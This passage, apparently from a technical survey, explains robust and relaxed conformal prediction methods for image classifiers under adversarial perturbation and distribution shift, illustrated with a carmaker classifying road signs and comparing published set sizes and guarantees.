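RSCP's theorem assumes the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can only average a finite number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that RSCP does not account for the difference. The guarantee therefore did not apply to the sets that the program computed, although those sets had maintained coverage in experiments.

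The obvious correction is to put a confidence bound on every calibration score, since the threshold depends on all of them. If the carmaker bounded each of its 999 scores with 99.9% confidence, and the errors were independent, the probability that all the bounds held would be only about 37%. Yan and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 scores, this probability would be about 0.0045%.

Their method, RSCP+, avoids the problem by treating the sampled average itself as the score. Every photograph gets fresh noise in the same way, so these averages are exchangeable and the rank argument applies to them directly. Sampling error then matters only for the new photograph. One error separates the clean photograph's sampled average from its exact average, and another does the same for the altered photograph. With $N$ noisy copies, each error is at most

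$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

except with probability $\beta$. The method calibrates at $1-\alpha+2\beta$ to pay for these two chances of failure. Writing $\hat s$ for the sampled average and $\hat q$ for the resulting threshold, it includes a label when

$$\hat s(x', y) - b \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat q + b) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The correction can make the prediction sets much larger. Yan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$ and $N = 256$, which makes $b$ about 0.116. With $r/\sigma = 0.5$, the correction then raises any threshold above about 0.64 past 1, the highest possible average score, so the set includes every label. The carmaker's threshold of 0.80 would give all 40 signs for every photograph. With 4,096 copies, $b$ falls to 0.029, and the same threshold admits only labels with an average score up to about 0.96.

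In Yan and colleagues' experiments, too, the corrected method with Gendler and colleagues' scores returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. The correction made the guarantee valid but left the sets uninformative, so Yan and colleagues had to change the score to make them informative again.

#### Changing the score

A small increase in the threshold admits few additional labels when few scores lie just above it. Yan and colleagues therefore apply a *post-training transformation*, or PTT, to the score before smoothing. The PTT first replaces each score by its rank among the scores of a further 500 labelled images, which spreads the true labels' scores evenly between 0 and 1. It then passes the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred at 0.9, which pushes lower values towards 0 and higher values towards 1, leaving few scores near the threshold.

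With this transformation and 256 noisy copies, the average set at radius 0.125 shrank from 10 labels to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26 on CIFAR-100. When the network's training also simulated the conformal procedure, the CIFAR-100 average fell to 18. On ImageNet, the transformation was not enough with the basic score, so Yan and colleagues also used a sharper inequality for the sampling error, which accounts for how much the scores of the noisy copies vary. The average set then had 59 of 1,000 labels at radius 0.25.

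#### Using more than the average

RSCP uses only a label's average score over noisy copies of a photograph, which discards information about how the scores vary. Suppose that a label scores exactly 0.5 on every noisy copy. With $r/\sigma = 0.5$, RSCP assumes that altering the photograph could raise the average to $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 0.69. The average could rise that far if half the copies scored 0 and half scored 1. But if practically every copy scores 0.5, the average cannot change, because the noisy copies of the altered photograph come from the same space of images.

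Zargarbashi and colleagues use this extra information in CDF-aware sets (CAS). They choose several score levels and estimate the share of noisy copies that score above and below each one. The smoothing formula limits how much each share can change, and together these limits give a bound on the average that is usually tighter. In their experiments, CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius, and the advantage grew with the radius.

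CAS can also apply its bounds at calibration time. The carmaker then computes 999 bounds in advance, instead of the 40 that the test-time version would need for every photograph on the road. To account for sampling error, CAS divides a small failure probability among the estimates for the calibration images and those for the candidate labels. With 1,000 categories, each estimate gets a tiny share, so its confidence interval is wide. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later found that with 2,000 copies and 90% coverage on ImageNet, CAS returned every label.

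#### One yes-or-no question

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduce the number of copies with BinCP, a method that records only whether each noisy copy's score is at most a threshold $\tau$. The carmaker fixes a proportion, say 60%. A calibration photograph passes if its true label scores at most $\tau$ on at least 60% of its noisy copies. The carmaker chooses the smallest $\tau$ at which 900 of the 999 photographs pass. By the rank argument, a new clean photograph then passes with probability at least 0.9.

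An adversary can reduce the proportion of copies that score at most $\tau$, but only to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.6) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is about 0.40 when $r/\sigma = 0.5$. The car therefore includes every label that scores at most $\tau$ on at least 40% of the noisy copies. The carmaker calculates this figure once, and it applies to every photograph and every label.

Sampling still needs a correction, but yes-or-no results allow an exact binomial interval, which is tighter than the inequalities for averages. On CIFAR-10, BinCP kept its sets small with about 150 copies, whereas the sets from CAS grew considerably with fewer than about 2,000. For the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also use a form of smoothing that lets them calculate the proportions exactly, so it needs no correction.

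### Bounds from inside the network

A carmaker with full access to its network can bound the scores without adding noise. In *verifiably robust conformal prediction* (VRCP), Jeary and colleagues use bound propagation to compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network could give each label within the ball. VRCP-I runs the verifier at test time, while VRCP-C runs it only on the calibration data. Neither needs a correction for sampling, and both work with any norm that the verifier supports.

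VRCP-C and VRCP-I differ mainly in speed. On a server, the verifier took about 0.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. At that rate, VRCP-C would need about eight minutes to process the carmaker's 999 photographs, after which the car could process new photographs at its usual speed. VRCP-I would need half a second for each new photograph, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. For a larger CIFAR-100 network, the verifier took about 7.2 seconds per image. However, VRCP-I gave slightly smaller sets in these experiments, and its radius can change from one photograph to the next.

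Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that on large networks, complete verifiers would take too long and faster ones would give bounds too loose to be useful. Massena and colleagues could not run VRCP on ImageNet at all. They use Lipschitz networks instead, in a method called lip-rcp. If $f(x)_y$ is the network's raw score for label $y$, the nonconformity score is

$$s(x,y) = 1 - \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f(x)_y - c}{T}\right)$$

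where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $c$ and $T$ set its centre and width. The curve's slope is never more than $1/(4T)$. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, the score can therefore change by at most

$$M = \frac{L\,r}{4T}$$

With $L = 1$, $T = 0.5$ and $r = 0.14$, $M$ is 0.07, which would raise a threshold of 0.80 to 0.87. A smaller $T$ separates likely labels from unlikely ones more sharply, but it increases $M$. Because $M$ is the same for every photograph, adjusting the threshold at calibration time or the scores at test time gives identical sets. The car runs the network once per photograph, as it would without protection. The method currently covers only the $\ell_2$ norm, and its bounds are tight only for a network built and trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

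### Comparing the set sizes

All of these results have a target coverage of 90%. "Runs" is the number of times that the method runs the network on a new image:

| Method | Reported by | Images | Norm and radius | Runs | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | Yan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.125 | 256 | 10 of 10 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | Yan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.125 | 256 | 2.29 of 10 |
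| RSCP+ with PTT | Yan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.125 | 4,096 | 1.82 of 10 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | Jeary and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.03 | 1,024 | 8.36 of 10 |
| VRCP-I | Jeary and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.03 | Verifier | 4.45 of 10 |
| VRCP-C | Jeary and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.03 | 1 | 5.02 of 10 |
| VRCP-I | Jeary and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 0.001 | Verifier | 2.26 of 10 |
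| RSCP+ with PTT, sharper correction | Yan and colleagues | ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 0.25 | 256 | 59 of 1,000 |
| CAS | Massena and colleagues | ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 0.02 | 1,024 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| lip-rcp | Massena and colleagues | ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 0.02 | 1 | 111 of 1,000 |

The settings differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking. RSCP+ with PTT appears to do far worse against a small attack than against a large one, with 8.36 labels at radius 0.03 and 2.29 at radius 0.125. The choice of noise and network probably explains this. Jeary and colleagues, who tested the smaller radius, and Yan and colleagues, who tested the larger, both set $\sigma$ to twice the radius. The shift was therefore 0.5 for both, and the smaller radius brought no benefit. If Jeary and colleagues had used the other team's $\sigma$ of 0.25, the shift would have been only 0.12. They also trained their network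 on cropped and mirrored images, whereas Yan and colleagues used one trained on noisy images. Gendler and colleagues had already found that smoothing gives large sets when the network performs poorly on noisy images.

The transformation was also unreliable in the tests by Jeary and colleagues. It gave either fairly small sets or all the labels, depending on which images it used for ranking, so the average size of 8.36 does not describe a typical set. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that, at radius 0.02, BinCP's sets were half the size of those Jeary and colleagues had published for VRCP. Smoothing can therefore give smaller sets than a verifier even at very small radii, if the noise suits the network.

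The comparison on ImageNet is also uneven. Massena and colleagues ran CAS with 1,024 copies per image, about a tenth of the number its inventors used, which makes the correction for sampling error severe. RSCP+ produced 59 labels at radius 0.25, fewer than the 111 that lip-rcp produced at radius 0.02. Speed is the clear advantage of lip-rcp, which took 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 7.9 seconds for CAS.

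Some of the radii are so small that the guarantee covers almost nothing. Colour values are stored in steps of about 0.004, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.001 contains no stored image except the clean one. An $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.02 allows the adversary to change 26 of the roughly 150,000 colour values in an ImageNet photograph by one step each. Results at 0.125 or 0.25 are more informative about protection against tampering, though even these radii exclude every sticker large enough to see.

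### One noisy copy

RCP1, a 2025 method, needs only one noisy copy of each photograph. It certifies the conformal procedure as a whole, whereas the methods above bound the scores.

The carmaker adds noise once to each of the 999 calibration photographs, computes the scores and sets a threshold in the usual way. The car adds noise once to the new photograph and returns every label whose score is at most the threshold. All 1,000 noisy photographs are exchangeable if the clean ones are, so coverage without an attack is at least $1-\alpha$.

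Now take one clean photograph and let $p$ be the probability, over the noise that the car will add, that its set contains the true label. Whether a set contains the true label is a yes-or-no outcome, so the smoothing formula applies to it. If the adversary moves the photograph by at most $r$, this probability cannot fall below

$$g(p) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Each photograph has its own $p$, and nobody knows these values. But the carmaker knows that they average at least 0.90, and this is enough because the curve $g$ bends upwards. When a curve bends upwards, the average of its values is never less than its value at the average. For example, if $p$ is 1 for half the photographs and 0.8 for the rest, the lower limits with $r/\sigma = 0.5$ are 1 and 0.63. They average 0.82, which is above $g(0.9)$, or 0.78. The coverage under attack is therefore at least

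$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and radius 0.25, a procedure with a nominal level of 90% has certified coverage of about 78%. To keep 90% coverage under attack, the carmaker reverses the calculation and calibrates at $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) + 0.5)$, or about 96.3%. It therefore uses the 963rd smallest calibration score instead of the 900th.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the required level rises quickly with the radius, from about 98.9% at radius 0.5 to about 99.95% at radius 1. With 999 calibration photographs, the level at radius 1 can be met only by returning every label, and the largest usable radius is about 0.90.

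This guarantee is weaker than robust coverage in one respect. Under robust coverage, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the set contains the true label for every altered version at once. RCP1's guarantee is an average over the noise that the car adds, and it applies only to an altered photograph that the adversary chooses before the car draws that noise. If malicious software can predict the car's random numbers, it can work out exactly which noisy image the network will receive and search for an alteration that makes this image fail, as it would when attacking an ordinary network. The calculation above then no longer limits the damage. The guarantee still holds if the adversary knows everything else, including the threshold and the noise in the calibration photographs.

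The same photograph can also get different sets on different runs, so an attacker who may submit it repeatedly has several chances to get a set that omits the true label. Keeping the random numbers secret matters for the sampled versions of RSCP+, CAS and BinCP too, because their confidence bounds also assume that the adversary chose the photograph before the noise was drawn. VRCP and lip-rcp use no noise, so they have no random numbers to keep secret.

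### A flawed bound for ordinary sets

Besides the missing sampling correction, the paper by Gendler and colleagues has an error in a second theorem, which was meant to give a minimum coverage for the ordinary sets under any attack within the ball. The theorem was for users who want to keep these smaller sets and know how badly an attack could affect them.

The theorem starts from the correct observation that if an attack can raise a score by at most $M$, a true label whose clean score is at most $\hat q - M$ stays in the ordinary set. Suppose the threshold $\hat q$ is 0.80, $M$ is 0.10, and 850 of the 999 calibration scores are at most 0.70. Under the theorem, minimum coverage is then 850/1,000, or 85%.

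Massena and colleagues found a mistake in this theorem that resembles overfitting. The rank argument gives 85% coverage for the 850th smallest score if the carmaker chooses the number 850 in advance. Here, the carmaker gets 850 by counting the same scores that it used to set the threshold. Another 999 photographs from the same source might easily give 835 or 865 with the same network and attack. The count is a reasonable estimate of the minimum coverage, but a carmaker with a lucky draw would guarantee more coverage than its cars achieve. Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the mistake when they generalized the theorem for CAS.

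The error affects only the claimed minimum for ordinary sets, which was an estimate presented as a guarantee. It does not affect the robust sets of either method, because the proof for a loosened threshold uses a rank fixed in advance. The published figures may still be close to the truth, since Gendler and colleagues calibrated on at least 5,000 images and the count varies little at that size. Massena and colleagues restore the guarantee by computing the count on a separate set of labelled data and allowing for sampling error.

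## Guarantees between the average case and the worst case

A robust prediction set must contain the true label however the adversary alters the photograph within the ball. To get this guarantee, the carmaker has to accept larger sets, a specially trained network or many extra runs. Four other methods are less demanding because they guarantee less. They differ in what they average over, and an attacker can look for cases where coverage is below the average.

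### Most perturbations instead of all

Worst-case methods return large sets even for clean photographs that are easy to classify, which makes extra work for anyone who has to act on them. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, therefore replace the worst alteration with a random one. Let $\varepsilon$ be a perturbation of length at most $r$, drawn from a distribution that the user states. *Probabilistically robust coverage* requires

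$$P\big(Y \in C(X + \varepsilon)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where the probability is over the photograph, its label and the perturbation together. Full robust coverage would require the set to contain $Y$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once.

Their algorithm, aPRCP, takes a quantile of quantiles. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the carmaker might proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100 random perturbations for each of the 999 calibration photographs and score the true label on every perturbed copy.
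2. For each photograph, keep the 96th smallest of its 100 scores. About 94.7% of perturbations of that photograph score no higher.
3. Sort the 999 numbers from step 2 and use the 950th smallest as the threshold.

For at least 95% of photographs, the set then contains the true label under at least 94.7% of perturbations, and $0.95 \times 0.947 \approx 0.90$. A parameter $s$ between 0 and $\alpha$ controls the split. The share of photographs is $1-\alpha+s$, and the share of perturbations is

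$$1 - \tilde\alpha = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha+s}$$

The example uses $s = 0.05$. At $s = 0$ the target is to cover every perturbation for 90% of photographs, and as $s$ approaches 0.1 the target becomes 90% of perturbations for nearly every photograph. These shares are exact for the true quantiles. Estimating the quantiles from 100 samples per photograph introduces an approximation error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows.

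The carmaker could meet the definition more simply by adding one random perturbation to each calibration photograph. If the new photograph also had a perturbation from the same distribution, all 1,000 photographs would be exchangeable and the ordinary rank argument would give 90% coverage. But the misses could then all fall on one tenth of the photographs, whose prediction sets might fail under every perturbation. The two quantiles limit how concentrated the misses can be.

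On CIFAR-100, Ghosh and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target coverage on adversarial images, while RSCP, the smoothing method from the previous section, far exceeded the target and returned large prediction sets. Their own method came closer to the target with smaller sets.

The only worst-case element left is the limit $r$ on the perturbation's length. The method also assumes that the perturbation is independent of the photograph, and an attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the perturbation to suit the photograph. Suppose the photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and the true label drops out of the set when the photograph moves by 0.05 in one particular direction. A random perturbation of length 0.5 typically moves it by about 0.009 in that direction, and reaches 0.05 less than once in ten million draws. An attacker can choose a perturbation of the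 same length that moves it by the full 0.5, ten times as far as necessary. The guarantee suits sensor noise or compression errors, if the carmaker can describe their distribution. Massena and colleagues therefore list the method as not certifiable without assumptions about the adversary's distribution.

### Calibrating on attacked photographs

The carmaker can also attack its own 999 photographs before calibrating, at a radius of 0.125, for example, instead of perturbing them at random. This keeps coverage at 90% or more if the adversary uses the same attack.

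A weaker attack normally raises scores less, so coverage goes above 90% and the sets are larger than necessary. A stronger attack pushes coverage below 90%. Coverage stays close to the target over a range of radii between these cases, and the width of that range depends on how quickly the attack raises scores as the radius grows.

The results of Gendler and colleagues on CIFAR-10 allow a rough estimate of the range of attack radii over which coverage stays close to 90%. The estimate assumes that the true labels' scores, suitably rescaled, follow a bell curve, and that an attack shifts the whole curve in proportion to its radius. With ordinary scores, an attack of radius 0.125 cut coverage from 90% to 27%. Calibrating at that radius would keep coverage between 88% and 92% only for attacks of radius 0.117 to 0.132. With smoothed scores and a network trained on noisy images, coverage fell only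 to 87%, and the range of radii would be about 0.03 to 0.21. So the method gives a useful range only for a network that already resists the attack fairly well.

Both ranges apply only to the attack the carmaker used. In the same model, an attack that raised scores twice as much at radius 0.125 would return the ordinary scores to 27% coverage. Calibration-time robustness avoids this problem because it uses an upper bound on each score instead of the score from the one bad alteration an attack finds.

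The guarantee therefore averages over photographs and calibration sets, and it covers the worst case only as far as the carmaker's own attack found it. An adversary can exploit this limit with a better algorithm, a larger radius or a different norm. The method is still a low-effort way to prepare for a known attack tool that many people use unmodified.

### Auditing ordinary sets at every radius

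Massena and colleagues leave the ordinary sets as they are and bound how far any attack could reduce their coverage. Fix the carmaker's 999 calibration photographs and its threshold of 0.80. Let $h$ be any attack that turns a photograph $x$ into an altered version $h(x, r)$ within distance $r$. Coverage under that attack is

$$\gamma_h(r) = P\big(Y \in C(h(X, r))\big)$$

A photograph is safe at radius $r$ if its true label scores at most 0.80 everywhere in the ball. No attack within that radius can remove the true label from a safe photograph's set, so $\gamma_h(r)$ is at least the share of safe photographs. The audit also gives an upper limit on coverage, which is the share of photographs whose true label scores at most 0.80 somewhere in the ball.

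With a Lipschitz network, the check takes very little computation. With the constants used earlier for lip-rcp, a change of length $r$ raises a score by at most $r/2$. A photograph is therefore safe at radius 0.14 if its true label's clean score is at most 0.73, and at radius 0.30 if that score is at most 0.65. The carmaker runs the network once on each of $m$ further labelled photographs, sorts the scores, and reads off the share of safe photographs at every radius.

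That share is only a sample estimate, so the audit adds a margin. Let $k(r)$ be the number of evaluation photographs that are not safe at radius $r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the evaluation set, the following holds for every radius at once:

$$\gamma_h(r) \;\ge\; 1 - \max\left\{p : P\big(\text{Bin}(m,p) \le k(r)\big) \ge \frac{\delta}{2(m-1)}\right\} - \frac1m$$

The maximum is the largest true rate of unsafe photographs that is still reasonably consistent with seeing only $k(r)$ of them. The proof applies this binomial bound at $m-1$ radii, chosen so that the true rate rises by at most $1/m$ between neighbouring ones. Any other radius lies between two of these, which accounts for the final $1/m$. Each of the $m-1$ bounds gets an equal part of $\delta/2$, and the other half of $\delta$ goes to the upper limit on coverage. Nobody needs to know the chosen radii,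 since they appear only in the proof. (The main theorem omits the $1/m$ that the detailed proof contains. With 5,000 photographs it is 0.02 percentage points.)

Suppose the carmaker uses 5,000 evaluation photographs and $\delta = 0.0001$, and finds that 4,250 (85%) are safe at radius 0.14. The bound then guarantees coverage of about 82.0% against every attack of that size. If the carmaker had chosen a single radius in advance and accepted 95% confidence, it could have claimed about 84.1%. With only 1,000 photographs and the same 85%, the bound that holds for every radius would guarantee about 78% at radius 0.14.

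Massena and colleagues used this $\delta$ in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 they calibrated on 3,000 images, evaluated on 5,000 and repeated this for 20 random draws. Lipschitz bounds gave less pessimistic limits than CROWN, a bound-propagation tool, but the two were applied to different networks, so the difference reflects the networks as well as the bounds. On larger datasets, including ImageNet with 35,000 evaluation images, they could audit only the Lipschitz networks. The audit doesn't change the ordinary prediction sets, so they stayed small.

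Of the four relaxations, this one stays closest to the worst case. It covers every attack and every radius, even when the adversary knows the threshold, and averages only over new photographs. It also applies to the carmaker's actual threshold, whereas ordinary coverage averages over calibration sets too. But it requires independent draws, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

The audit does not itself make the system more robust. If the guaranteed coverage is 82%, an adversary may be able to cause misses on up to 18% of photographs, and those whose true label scores just under 0.80 are the easiest targets. If the carmaker finds 82% too low, it could raise its threshold, but it would then need a fresh evaluation set, because a threshold chosen to pass the audit is no longer independent of the audit data.

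### A proxy for an expensive certificate

The fourth method relaxes the certificate instead of the prediction set. Smoothing needs thousands of runs of the network for every photograph, and most photographs that reach a car have not been altered. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the smoothing certificate only during calibration, to tune a test that needs little computation and replaces the certificate on the road. They call the result a proxy certificate, or ProxC.

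The car first takes a vote over 50 noisy copies to get a label. It then adds noise to the photograph once more, and approves the label if the network's score for it on this copy (here higher is better) exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise it abstains. A false approval occurs when an alteration has changed the label and the proxy approves it anyway. The guarantee is

$$E\left[\max_{x' \in B(X)} \mathbf 1\{f(x') \ne f(X)\}\; P_\varepsilon\big(\text{proxy approves } x' + \varepsilon\big)\right] \le \alpha$$

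The maximum is over every alteration in the ball, so that part is still worst-case. The expectation averages over clean photographs and calibration sets, and $P_\varepsilon$ averages over the car's noise.

To choose $\lambda$, the carmaker runs the full smoothing certificate on each calibration photograph, which requires no true labels. If a clean photograph has a certificate, no alteration in the ball can change its predicted label, so it cannot lead to a false approval. Only uncertified photographs can, so the carmaker adds noise once to each of these and uses conformal risk control to raise $\lambda$ until the proxy approves few enough of them.

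"Few enough" has to allow for the attack. By the same reasoning as for RCP1, the smoothing formula limits how far an alteration can raise the average rate at which the proxy approves uncertified photographs. For a 5% limit under attack with $r = 0.14$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the rate on clean photographs must be at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - 0.28\big) \approx 0.027$$

With 999 calibration photographs, the proxy may approve up to 26 uncertified ones.

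#### What 5% permits

On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ProxC approved 56.11% of photographs using one run for certification, while smoothing approved 70.06% using 1,950. Both methods need another 50 runs to find the label, for totals of 51 and 2,000.

The 5% limit is a share of all photographs, including the ones that the proxy rejects. A user who sees only approved labels cares about a different rate. If 56.11% of photographs are approved and 5% of all photographs are false approvals, then $0.05/0.5611$, or about 9%, of approvals are wrong. The measured rate was 2.29% of all photographs, which is about 4% of approvals. The table gives the same calculation for other radii, with ResNet-50 and $\sigma = 0.5$:

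| Radius | Smoothing approves | ProxC approves | Wrong approvals permitted, share of approvals | Measured, share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 17.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | None | – | – |

The measured figures come from unattacked photographs and count every approved photograph that lacks a smoothing certificate, whether or not an alteration could change its label. At radius 0.14, the calibration aims for a rate of at most 2.7% on unattacked photographs, so the measured 2.29% is expected. It does not show that the rate would be equally low under attack.

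Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed for smoothed classifiers. At radius 0.12, the proxy approved 44.9% of the attacked images, and false approvals made up 0.69% of all images. The average false-approval rate stayed below 5% at every radius where calibration succeeded. A stronger attack could raise this rate, but the proof limits it to 5%, apart from the 0.1% chance of error they allow in the smoothing certificates.

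At radius 0.75, the permitted rate on clean photographs is below 0.1%, and the 200 to 500 calibration images in these experiments were too few to establish a rate that low. The carmaker's 999 images would be enough up to a radius of about 0.72. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image wastes less of the allowance. With the vision transformer, it raised approvals at radius 0.50 from 37.5% to 49.8% and made radius 0.75 usable.

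Like an ordinary certificate, the 5% limit doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. The proxy's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 was 48.53%, and it approved an incorrect label for about 8 in every 100 unattacked photographs.

#### Checking the rejected photographs

The carmaker can run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a photograph. This raised the approval rate to 72.35%, 2.29 percentage points above smoothing alone. The additional approvals are exactly those that smoothing would have refused. Certification took 779 runs per photograph on average, 2.5 times fewer than smoothing. That average assumes that the proxy rejects 39.9% of photographs, but its approval rate of 56.11% implies 43.9%, which would mean about 857 runs. At radius 0.50, certification took only 1.33 times fewer runs than smoothing.

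This arrangement recovers approvals but does not restore the pointwise guarantee, because the second check runs only on rejected photographs and so never examines those that were wrongly approved.

#### Where the errors fall

The average also hides differences between classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 6% of all approvals were false, meaning that the image lacked a smoothing certificate, but the rate was 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. The false approvals were mostly for images that scored just above the threshold. Among images with a proxy score between 0.66 and 0.88, 10 to 11% were false approvals, compared with 0.1% in the top tenth of scores. An attacker with a copy of the network would therefore look for images that barely qualify. Separate thresholds for each class would reduce the imbalance but require more calibration images.

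The false-approval rate at this radius also depends on which images are drawn for calibration. Its standard deviation was 1.7 percentage points over 500 random calibration sets of 100 images, and 0.6 with sets of 1,000. Predictable noise and repeated submissions also weaken the protection, as they do for RCP1.

### Where an average is enough

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest proxy certificates for auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness and processing large volumes of content. In these uses the total number of errors matters more than any single error, and people can correct errors later. The carmaker might have a similar use if its cars send in photographs to update a shared map of road signs. Many cars would photograph each sign, so the labels from other photographs would outvote one falsely approved label.

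For a car approaching a junction, however, one misread stop sign may be enough to cause a crash. The adversary may also choose when to act. Suppose malicious software can alter one photograph in a thousand without being noticed, and the proxy's false approvals all come from a vulnerable 5% of photographs. If the software chooses photographs at random, about 5% of its alterations succeed. If it monitors the camera feed and alters only vulnerable photographs, nearly all its alterations could succeed, but they would still affect only about 0.1% of all photographs, far below the 5% limit.

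Waiting also works against the other three relaxations, since each averages over clean photographs, but it doesn't work against a pointwise certificate. For stop signs, the carmaker should therefore run the full certificate on the labels that the proxy approves, though this loses most of the saving. It could accept the proxy's answer for parking signs, where a mistake does little harm.

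## Shifted, arbitrary and poisoned data

Every coverage guarantee so far requires the clean photograph to come from the same source as the 999 calibration photographs. This condition can fail even if nobody alters the photograph that reaches the car. For example, winter may bring more night driving, or a dishonest contractor may mislabel some of the calibration photographs. The guarantee the carmaker can still give depends on how much it knows about the change.

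### Reweighting for a known shift

Suppose that 10% of the photographs in the original source were taken at night, and that the ordinary threshold covers 94% of daytime photographs and 54% of night-time ones. Overall coverage is then 90%. In December, half the photographs come from night driving, and coverage falls to 74%.

This is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it by giving more weight to calibration points that are more common in the new source. Let $w(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the input $x$ is under the new source than under the old one. For a new photograph $x$, the weights are

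$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

The threshold is the smallest score for which the weights of the calibration scores at or below it add up to at least $1-\alpha$. The new photograph's weight, $p_{n+1}$, is assigned to a score of infinity. If all the weights are equal, the rule gives the 900th smallest score, as before.

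In December, night-time photographs are five times as common as they were, and daytime ones about 0.56 times as common. If the calibration set has 900 daytime and 99 night-time photographs, their ratios add up to 500 and 495. A new night-time photograph adds 5, for a total of 1,000. The carmaker goes up the sorted scores, adding up the ratios, until the sum reaches 900. Using the score at that point as the threshold restores 90% coverage for the December mix.

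The unequal weights make the threshold less stable. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. Here it is about 360, so coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 360 equally weighted photographs.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 random splits of the data. They created a shift by resampling the test points with known probabilities. Ordinary conformal prediction, with a target of 90%, covered 90.2% of the original test points but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage of the shifted points to 90.8%.

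A carmaker would need many unlabelled December photographs to estimate the ratio. The old source must also be able to produce every input that the new one can. If the calibration source contains no snow, no choice of weights can show how the network performs in snow. A related method handles *label shift*, where some signs become more common but each kind of sign looks the same as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this method to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

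The guarantee does not cover an attacker who studies the threshold and then chooses photographs that fail. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard covariate shift requires a test distribution that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the calibration data. Later work allows some dependence, but the carmaker would need to know how the attacker's choices depend on its data.

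### How much coverage an unknown shift can cost

If the carmaker doesn't know the likelihood ratio, it can still bound the loss of coverage using the distance between the old and new sources. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If all 999 calibration photographs come from one source and the new photograph comes from another at distance 0.03, coverage is at least 87%, because changing the source of one photograph changes the probability of a miss by at most 0.03.

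Calibration photographs collected over a long period may themselves come from different sources. For this case, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration point a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which the user fixes in advance. If $Z_i$ is the $i$-th photograph with its label and the data points are independent, then

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{TV}(Z_i, Z_{n+1})}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

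Their general version does not require independence. It compares the whole data sequence with the same sequence after swapping the new point and the $i$-th calibration point. The factor of 2 arises because a swap changes two positions.

Suppose the source drifts slowly, so that each step back in the calibration sequence adds at most 0.0001 to the distance from the new photograph's source. With equal weights, the bound allows a coverage loss of about 10 percentage points. If each photograph instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the maximum loss is $2 \times 0.0001/(1-0.99)$, or 2 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 200. After a sudden change, the same weights limit the loss to $0.99^k$ once $k$ photographs from the new source are in the calibration set, so it takes about 300 new photographs to bring the limit below 5 points.

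The bound also holds if the distances are measured between scores instead of photographs. This can make the bound much smaller, since photographs from two seasons may be easy to tell apart but produce similar scores.

Barber and colleagues tried the weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values against a target of 90%. Weights with the factor 0.99 raised this to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, both methods had coverage close to 90%. In theory, too, fixed weights preserve the full guarantee if there is no shift, whereas weights based on a wrong likelihood ratio may not.

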